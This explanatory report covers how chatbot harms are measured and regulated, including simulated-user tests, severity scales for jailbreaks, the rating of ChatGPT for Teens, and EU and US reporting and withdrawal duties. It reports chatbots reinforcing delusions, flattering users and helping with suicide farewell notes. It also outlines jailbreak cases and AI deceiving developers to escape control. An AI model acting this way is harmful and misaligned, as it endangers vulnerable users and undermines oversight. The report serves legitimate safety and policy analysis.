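Testers can simulate rare conversations instead of waiting for them to occur. The largest independent test so far comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published the results of more than 50,000 simulated conversations, in which 157 AI-generated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 model versions from eight developers. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

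The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. Some older models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newest models encouraged or facilitated suicide. However, these models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes.

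Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model may recommend getting support and then write the farewell note anyway. A test that only checks for a crisis line would pass that reply. Transluce also found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the consumer apps were generally no safer than the same models accessed through an API. This matters because most outside testers use the API and could not otherwise be sure that their results applied to the apps.

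Multiplying the 36% by the number of ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis would not give a valid incident count, because Transluce chose difficult cases and people in a real crisis may write quite differently from simulated users. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real conversations to make the simulations more realistic, but clinicians have had mixed opinions about how realistic simulated users are in this kind of test.

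Other tests give up some realism to compare models more fairly. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models. The messages, one for each day of an imaginary month, come from a stressed, isolated man who gradually develops psychosis. The researchers based him on documented cases, and a clinical psychologist checked the script. His messages are fixed in advance, so a model's replies can't calm him or make him worse. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on day 30 instead of answering, and whoever scores the test has to decide whether that counts as safe.

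*DelusionEval* (2026) takes real conversations from people who reported psychological harm, gives a new model each conversation up to a given point and examines its next reply. The excerpts come from only 18 people and most are limited to 20 messages, whereas the conversations that cause the most concern may run to hundreds. Jared Moore, a researcher who had tested chatbots with invented messages, also turned to real chat logs. He told Tech Policy Press in *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* that he wanted to see how these problems appear in people's actual interactions.

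Tests like these are the best way to compare two versions of a model before release. If a new version reinforces delusions in 30% of simulated conversations and the old one in 10%, the company has a good reason to hold the new version back, even without knowing how many real users would be affected.

### Whether sycophancy changes what people do

Sycophancy tests also measure replies, and their scores depend heavily on the test, as the results for SmolLM3 showed. Comparing a score with human behaviour can make it easier to interpret. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. This comparison provides a reference point other than zero, though it doesn't establish how much endorsement is right.

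The same paper's experiments, with about 1,600 participants, also showed that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. Because participants were randomly assigned to a model, the difference between the groups can be attributed to the replies. Surveys and chat logs give much weaker evidence of causation, since people who are already sure of themselves may seek out agreement.

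Such experiments are of limited use for counting serious harm. They measured people's intentions soon afterwards, and no ethics board would let researchers expose suicidal people to a dangerously agreeable chatbot. They are also too small to detect rare harms. If sycophancy seriously harmed one user in 10,000, an experiment with 1,600 people would most likely include no such case.

### Why a death does not give a rate

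NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her death raises serious questions about what a chatbot should do when a user confides such thoughts, but we can't estimate from one case how often chatbots contribute to deaths.

Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be 90,000 suicides a year among a billion chatbot users, even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, there would be 90,900, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, there would be 89,100. That is a difference of 1,800 deaths a year, but a full count of suicides among users would be very large in either case. In practice, the count would be very small, because most of these deaths would never be publicly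 connected with a chatbot.

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of people exposed and an estimate of what would have happened to them if they hadn't been. People in crisis may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so comparing users with non-users isn't enough. It would be best to compare people whom the company had randomly given different versions of the model. But companies seldom learn that a user has died, and death records don't include the people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

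One death can still justify action. If the transcript shows a chatbot giving someone instructions for suicide, the company has evidence of how severe the failure is and how it happens, and can test whether its safeguards fail again. It would still need a scan or a test to find out how common the failure is.

### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose a company checks n conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, it needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

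A small A/B test, like those OpenAI ran before the April 2025 update, may miss rare but serious failures. In a hypothetical test, the new version handles 20,000 conversations without a serious failure. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 6,700, which would mean 75,000 failures a week in a product with 500 million weekly users who each have one conversation. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the test would have an 82% chance of finding no failures, and the full release would produce about 5,000 a week.

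Showing that an update has made things worse takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about this many conversations:

7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting an increase from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million conversations per version. A/B tests can easily detect that users like a new model slightly more, because nearly every user provides some evidence, but they are much worse at detecting that a rare harmful behaviour has doubled.

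These figures hold only if every conversation is independent and the company recognises every failure, and neither is likely. Ten conversations with the same person provide less evidence than ten with different people, especially if only certain people are vulnerable. If the company's classifier catches half of all failures, the company needs 600,000 clean conversations instead of 300,000.

The same arithmetic applies to simulated tests. Transluce ran about 650 conversations per model version on average, so finding no failures of a given kind would rule out a rate above roughly 0.5% among users like its simulated ones. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes a smaller framework, SIM-VAIL, which used 810 conversations to test nine chatbots with 30 user profiles, an average of three for each combination of chatbot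 and profile. Three conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, so the results are more reliable for broad patterns than for any single combination.

Testing only high-risk conversations can still greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a failure happens only with suicidal users, who account for 0.15% of conversations. An overall rate of 1 in 100,000 would then mean a rate of 1 in 150 among those users, and about 450 test conversations without a failure would be enough to rule out a higher rate. This works only if the simulated users resemble real ones and the failure doesn't affect anyone else. For example, these tests could miss an update that slowly drew healthy people into delusions.

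Once a large product is released, conversations are no longer scarce. At 500 million conversations a week, ChatGPT would generate 300,000 in about six minutes. If OpenAI first gave an update to 1% of users, they would generate that many in about ten hours.

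## Rating the severity of a failure

An incident rate counts every failure equally. One bad reply in 100,000 may be tolerable if the reply is rude, but not if it gives a suicidal person instructions for suicide. A threshold therefore needs a severity rating as well as an incident rate. Regulators of medicines and consumer products have used severity ratings for decades. AI developers have started drafting their own, but mostly for jailbreaks, where the danger comes from an attacker, and much less for the harm a chatbot can do to its user.

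### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

In early July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

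Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if only some of the output works, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good parts.
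- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

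Anthropic adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Addition suits a scale whose levels rise exponentially. If each extra point doubles the danger, for example, a jailbreak with three more points than another is eight times as dangerous, whichever axes the points come from.

This logic fails when the capability gain is zero, because doubling zero still gives zero. A famous one-line prompt might work on every kind of attack yet reveal only what is already in textbooks. It would score points for breadth, ease and discoverability, and could outrank a secret technique that helps experts. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when the capability gain is zero and assigns CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive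 tasks is rated CJS-4, and a database attack that common tutorials already teach is rated CJS-0.

Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in very widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others. Adding up the axis scores can understate the danger in all of these cases. Because the level can't be lowered, a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model can't use the review to make them seem less severe. But the developer still chooses the axis scores, and a 0 for capability gain cancels the other three.

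### How a rating can fall to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds this flaw. In two versions, the year is 2021 and no other tool can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak is severe. In the third, set in the present day, the model does the same thing, but every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0.

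Comparing a model with other tools makes sense for hacking, because an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another. Withdrawing the first would inconvenience defenders and hardly slow the attacker. But if five companies release models that find the same dangerous flaw, none of the jailbreaks scores above zero, because each company can point to the other four. A single company with poor safeguards could lower the rating for the whole industry. The scale's maintainers would have to specify which tools count as the baseline, and on what date, before it could be used as a threshold.

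### Scoring the report behind the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic has published enough about Amazon's jailbreak to score it roughly. Weaker models reproduced all the results in the report. Based on that finding, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, even though a worldwide suspension followed it.

The other axes would have suggested a more severe failure. The technique found several vulnerabilities, so its breadth was probably above 0, and it took little prompting skill. Its discoverability is ambiguous. Amazon reported it privately, which suggests a 0, but it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix it, and Anthropic gives the top score to anything so easy to find that it might as well be public. If these three axes added up to 5 points, for example, raising the capability gain from 0 to 1 would raise the total from 0 to 6.

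The rating thus depends almost entirely on whether the capability gain was really zero, which is disputed. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, the jailbreak apparently let researchers extract information useful for cyberattacks. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that pose a national security threat. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities and allowed only routine defensive work. Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the output in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about harder tasks.

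Anthropic wrote the scale after the suspension, and the axis that decides this case repeats the company's defence, so a score of CJS-0 does not independently confirm that defence. The criterion may still be a good one, and Amazon itself is helping to draft the framework. But someone else would need to do the scoring, with access to the full report.

### Lessons from rating software flaws

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, welcomes the idea but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. For years, US federal agencies set their repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, which did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer was exposed to the internet. The article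 cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced the scores with a decision procedure that accounts for such circumstances.

The CJS scale has the same gap, because none of its axes covers whether anyone is using the jailbreak. If a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique against Fable 5, as officials reportedly suspected, reviewers could have accounted for this only by raising the level at their discretion. The scale also leaves out what the model is connected to. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

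The newsletter recommends that an independent body maintain the scale, for the same reason that software vendors shouldn't grade their own flaws. Its first choice is OWASP, a nonprofit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but companies that rate their own failures do have a conflict of interest.

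In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, which suggests that developers are converging on what to measure. Agreeing on what to do at each level is harder. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, but it has not named a level at which it would suspend a model.

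*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They would rate how dangerous a model is, whereas the CJS scale rates how badly its safeguards have failed.

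### The FDA's three recall classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much simpler scale for food, medicines and medical devices. Its recall regulations, in Part 7 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, define three classes:

- *Class I:* there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious health consequences or death.
- *Class II:* the product may cause temporary or medically reversible health consequences, or the probability of serious ones is remote.
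- *Class III:* the product is not likely to cause any harm to health.

FDA staff choose a recall's class by considering whether anyone has already been injured, how serious an injury could be and how likely one is. They also assess the danger to particular groups, such as children, and pay special attention to the people at greatest risk.

A recall can count as Class I before anyone is hurt. That would suit chatbots, because proving that one caused harm can take years. The emphasis on those at greatest risk would also help, because a reviewer who considered only the average reader would choose too low a class. When ChatGPT praised a user for stopping medication, for example, the danger to an average reader was remote, but a serious outcome was considerably more likely for someone with a psychotic illness.

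The classes are less useful for deciding whether to start a recall, because the FDA generally assigns them after a company has already decided on or begun one. The class then helps determine how far the recall should reach, whether to warn the public and how thoroughly to check that it worked. The regulations also give no numbers for "reasonable probability" or "remote", so two competent reviewers could disagree about how to classify a chatbot that seriously harms one user in 100,000.

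### The EU's product risk matrix

Under the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous consumer products, an assessor combines the severity of an injury with its numerical probability over the product's lifetime. The assessor describes step by step how the injury could happen. For example, a hammer's head breaks, a piece flies towards the user and the piece hits an eye. The assessor then multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of the injury.

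Severity has four levels. A level 1 injury needs no more than first aid. A level 2 injury may require a visit to an emergency department, but the person more or less recovers within about six months. A level 3 injury normally requires a hospital stay and has effects that last longer or are permanent. Level 4 covers death and severe disability.

The assessor then looks up the combination of severity and probability in a table. For a possibly fatal injury, the risk is low if the probability is below one in a million, medium up to one in 100,000, high up to one in 10,000 and serious above that. Less severe injuries have to be more probable to reach the same rating, and an injury that needs only first aid never counts as a serious risk.

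A chatbot's rating on this matrix depends heavily on the period and the group of users the assessor chooses. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a chatbot harms 750 of its billion users in a week, and that the harm could be fatal. The weekly probability per user is below one in a million, so the risk is low. Over a year, if different people are harmed each week, the chatbot harms 39,000 people, or about one user in 26,000, and the risk is high. If the assessor looks only at the 1.5 million users who showed signs of planning suicide, the probability is one in 2,000 in a single week, and the risk is serious.

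The guidelines use a hammer's expected lifetime as the assessment period. A hosted model has no obvious equivalent, since its maker may update it every few weeks while the same person uses it for years. The user's period of exposure would be the more sensible choice, because an update doesn't undo harm that has already built up.

The matrix also rates the risk to one user and leaves out the number of users. A one-in-two-million chance of death is a low risk for one person using a hammer or chatbot, but it means 500 deaths among a billion users. Few physical products have had that many users, so the omission matters more for AI.

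### Harm that builds up over many conversations

Little of the CJS scale applies to sycophancy. Capability gain is judged against what other tools can do, which is the wrong comparison for someone whose chatbot is feeding a delusion. That person isn't looking for the model most willing to agree with them, and the harm is just as great if a competitor's product would have done the same. Ease and discoverability are meant for cases where an attacker has to find a technique. A sycophantic model can harm people who use it in the ordinary way, so a more relevant criterion would be how ordinary the harmful conversations were.

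Breadth is easier to adapt. A model that flatters people only about their poetry is less worrying than one that also endorses their medical and financial decisions and their suspicions about their families.

The FDA classes and the EU matrix fit better because they rate what happens to the user, but an assessor has to apply them to the whole course of the conversations, including what the model failed to do as the warning signs got worse. Telling a user once that her theory is fascinating would be Class III at worst, but telling her so every night for three months while she stops sleeping and seeing friends might be Class I.

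The US National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*, which researchers use to report side effects in drug trials, has grades from 1 (mild) to 5 (death) and includes psychiatric effects. Delusions are grade 2 if the symptoms are moderate, grade 3 if they are severe, and grade 4 if they threaten the life of the patient or someone else, or require a hospital stay. Companies, clinicians and courts could use these definitions to describe a case in the same terms. However, a company usually sees only the conversation, and a grade measures how ill someone became, not whether the chatbot contributed.

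Sharma and colleagues rated Claude conversations in a way that is closer to what a company can measure. They graded the model's behaviour separately from its apparent effect on the user, so a company using this method could act on a severe distortion before learning whether anyone had believed it. But each rating covers one conversation, so a pattern spread over fifty mild conversations could go unnoticed.

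### The "unacceptable" rating of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media has a severity scale that covers psychological harm and a published threshold to go with it. *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, from its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, explains both. Like the EU's matrix, the scale combines consequence with likelihood, which runs from "unlikely" through "infrequent", "occasional" and "probable" to "expected".

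| Consequence of the harm | Rating if the harm is unlikely | Rating if it is expected | When the rating becomes "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minimal | Low | Never |
| Limited | Minimal | Moderate | Never |
| Considerable | Low | High | Never |
| Significant | Moderate | Unacceptable | From "probable" upwards |
| Severe | High | Unacceptable | From "infrequent" upwards |

The Institute does not average its findings, because good homework help would then offset a failure in a life-or-death conversation. It also considers the number of users. But it gives no figures for "infrequent" or "probable", and describes its ratings as expert judgements, not the output of a formula.

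The Institute adds a numerical test for a few dangers it calls Red Lines, such as suicide, disordered eating and delusions. A chatbot must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. The Institute set the figure high because a single miss can be fatal, though it does not expect perfection.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. On 7 October the Youth AI Safety Institute rated it an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access until independent tests showed that the protections worked. The Institute's paper, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), describes more than 4,000 test prompts, about half of them from before the launch. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 distinct mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The Institute compared the replies to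 those 201 before and after the launch.

| What the reply contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT missed the 95% threshold on three of the five Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource, both before and after the launch. ChatGPT generally did not give methods of self-harm or take part in sexual roleplay, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound, so the rating is based largely on help that it failed to offer.

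The result depends on what counts as detecting a crisis. A chatbot that urges a teenager to tell her mother at once may have detected the danger, but its reply offers none of the three resources. A threshold for missed cases also needs a limit on false alarms, since a chatbot that attached a hotline to every message would score 100%. ChatGPT offered crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although none of the prompts called for them, and teenagers may learn to ignore such advice.

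The rating is better supported than the comparison with the earlier version. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, and a fall from 77% to 74% on 201 prompts could easily be chance. But chance can't explain the gap between 74% and 95%.

OpenAI rejected the findings, and its strongest objection concerned alerts to parents. Testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour on some, without triggering an alert. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that much of this testing took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The objection therefore weakens the finding about alerts but does not refute it.

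In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said that "the bulk" of the testing might have ended before parental controls were active. That would not explain the missing referrals, because ChatGPT can mention a hotline whether or not a parent has linked an account. OpenAI also told Fried that in its own larger-scale data, hotline information appeared more often for users under 18. That could reflect better detection, more users in crisis or more false alarms. To answer the Institute, OpenAI would need to publish the share of real crises in which ChatGPT offered help.

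Common Sense Media's funding complicates the dispute, though it isn't obvious which way it might bias the ratings. The organization receives funding from OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists both the OpenAI Foundation and its competitor Anthropic among the Institute's funders, and reports that Common Sense Media has rated Anthropic's Claude a "moderate risk". A harsh rating of one funder is some evidence of independence, but it also benefits the other.

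The only documented change after the Institute shared its draft is that OpenAI updated a help page to say that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. OpenAI did not turn off teenagers' access. The rating was not entirely new, since Common Sense Media had called ChatGPT's mental health support an unacceptable risk in November 2025. That same month, Common Sense Media (2025) also found Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for this purpose. When most of the leading products fail, parents can't use a rating to choose among them, and a company has less reason to fear being the only one to withdraw.

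The Institute's rating of emotional dependence also shows how a matrix can underrate gradual harm. When a tester said her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The Institute found such language throughout its tests but rated the product a "high" risk on human connection, one step below "unacceptable". On the matrix, a harm with "considerable" consequences cannot be rated above "high", even if every user is expected to experience it. The rating would be "unacceptable" only if the Institute judged the consequences "significant" or "severe", which requires evidence of how months of such conversations affect a teenager.

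## Legal triggers for reporting and withdrawal

No one has to act on a severity rating unless a law attaches a duty to it. The law may require a company to report an incident to an authority, in which case the product can stay in use, or to withdraw the product from use. AI laws impose reporting duties more readily than withdrawal duties, and mostly leave withdrawal to a regulator or court.

A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ. A company offers a general-purpose chatbot, which runs on its own advanced model, in the EU, the United States and China. It releases an update that makes the chatbot sycophantic. Over two months, the company learns of four users who killed themselves after the chatbot had endorsed their despair. Its scans also find 2,000 users whose delusions the chatbot reinforced. Nobody can prove what would have happened to any of these people without the update.

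| Law | Does it apply yet? | Must the company report? | Must it withdraw the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | Very probably | Only if the Commission requests it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No, because the chatbot is not high-risk | No, for the same reason |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | No | No |
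| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Yes | Only if a hosted chatbot is a "consumer product" | Only by order, and with the same proviso |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Yes, since January 2026 | Not these incidents | Only if it lacks a suicide protocol, or a court orders it |
| China's generative AI measures | Yes, since August 2023 | If the replies count as illegal content | It must stop illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service |

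### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

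A single death is therefore enough. The word "indirectly" is important for chatbots, because the user always acts between the reply and the injury.

The duties depend on the type of AI. *Article 73* covers high-risk systems, meaning those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, or as safety parts of regulated products. Their providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. These are maximums, and a provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that the system caused it.

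Article 73 also requires a company to tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that overwrote a faulty model while looking for the fault could breach this rule, so companies would be wise to keep a copy of the withdrawn version. The national authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures.

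None of this helps in the hypothetical case, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. Article 73 took effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, the reporting duty applies to few systems, if any.

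The relevant duty for a chatbot is in *Article 55*, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents explicitly excludes this duty.

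The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, supplies the missing deadlines. They run from the day a company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
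- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, to fundamental rights, or to property or the environment.

Under the Code, a company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The company in the example doesn't need to know whether the four people would have lived without the chatbot. If their transcripts make it reasonably likely that the chatbot was involved, the company has ten days to report the first death. The worst delusions would qualify as serious harm to mental health, and the company could put similar incidents in the same report.

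The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Companies that sign the Code also promise to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. Such monitoring would have been useful in April 2025, when users were posting ChatGPT's replies and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

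### When EU authorities can force a withdrawal

Reporting the deaths would not oblige the company to take the update down. Under *Article 20* of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. But this duty covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus has postponed it too. A system could also hurt people without triggering the duty, which depends on non-compliance rather than injury.

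For general-purpose models, *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The article also lets the Commission request milder mitigation measures, but only if there is "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on recalls has no such condition, although a recall is more drastic. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

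Companies that sign the Code also commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, as necessary, if they no longer consider its systemic risks acceptable. They write their own criteria for what is acceptable, so lenient criteria would weaken the commitment. A serious incident can also require a signatory to revise the report in which it justifies the model's risks to the AI Office. A few deaths could therefore force the company to defend keeping the model in use, but would not force a withdrawal.

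Authorities can also act against the chatbot as a system. Under *Article 79*, if an authority finds that a risky system breaches the Act, it must require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict or remove the system itself. A recital reproduced by Springlex limits this procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and those that violate the transparency rules. To use the procedure here, the authority would need to show that the chatbot was prohibited.

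The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI would be hard to apply to an update that accidentally trained a model to flatter its users. The Act bans AI that uses "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The distortion need only be an effect of the techniques, but the company would deny that the techniques were purposeful. A regulator might reply that the company kept the update running after learning what it did. No court has settled which reading is right.

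The Omnibus contains a much clearer trigger for another kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems meant to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. A regulator facing another case like Grok's could test both of these conditions by prompting the system, without counting victims or waiting for an injury, but no equivalent rule exists for sycophancy.

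The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole authority over most systems that run on their provider's own model, and over those built into very large online platforms, so the Office supervises the chatbot in the example. It can order a recall, but it must tell the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules, and it must publish that decision. Anthropic had neither safeguard when the US government sent its confidential letter in June.

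If a national authority asks the AI Office to step in, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. At the invented rate used earlier, 750 people a week, the update would harm about 13,000 people in that time. OpenAI restored the old version five days after it began releasing the update. EU law allows penalties for a company that refuses to withdraw a dangerous update, but the public depends on the company to withdraw it quickly.

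### California's threshold of 50 casualties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

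SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

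There are four types of critical safety incident: harm from such a catastrophe, theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The four suicides fit none of these. Even 60 deaths would probably not qualify, because they would have happened in 60 separate conversations and flattery is not one of the three forms. Lowering the threshold from 50 to three would therefore not bring sycophancy within the law. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap for hacking, where a breach that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm could fall below both the casualty and damage thresholds.

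SB 53 also gives the state no power to order a model's withdrawal. It mainly requires transparency, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It is deliberately less strict than SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. California's governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which Politico published in October 2026, would give the government a narrow power to block models. The government would have to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, so it imposes no duties.

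Under such a rule, officials could not have suspended Fable 5 by letter, and a single narrow jailbreak would have been weak evidence for a judge. The rule would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would do little about the sycophantic update. The four deaths have already happened, so they would satisfy a requirement of imminent harm, but they would hardly count as a catastrophe if courts understood the word as SB 53 does.

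### Whether a chatbot is a product

American consumer law has a far lower threshold. Under Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, makers, distributors and retailers must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. "Immediately" means within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure may normally take up to ten working days to investigate.

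This trigger requires neither an injury nor proof of a defect. To decide whether a hazard is substantial, the CPSC considers the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold and the severity of the risk. If the product were a toaster, four deaths linked to one update would very likely be enough to require a report. A report is not a recall, however. Most companies agree on a recall with the CPSC. If a company doesn't, the agency can hold a hearing and then order it to stop sales and offer a repair, replacement or refund.

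Section 37 of the same law requires a manufacturer to report lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from one model of a product if courts or settlements resolve at least three of them within a set two-year period. Settlements count even if the company admits nothing. Character.AI agreed to settle five families' cases in 2026, so it might have crossed this threshold if its chatbot were a consumer product. Counting lawsuits per model suits AI badly, because a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could argue that each version was a new model.

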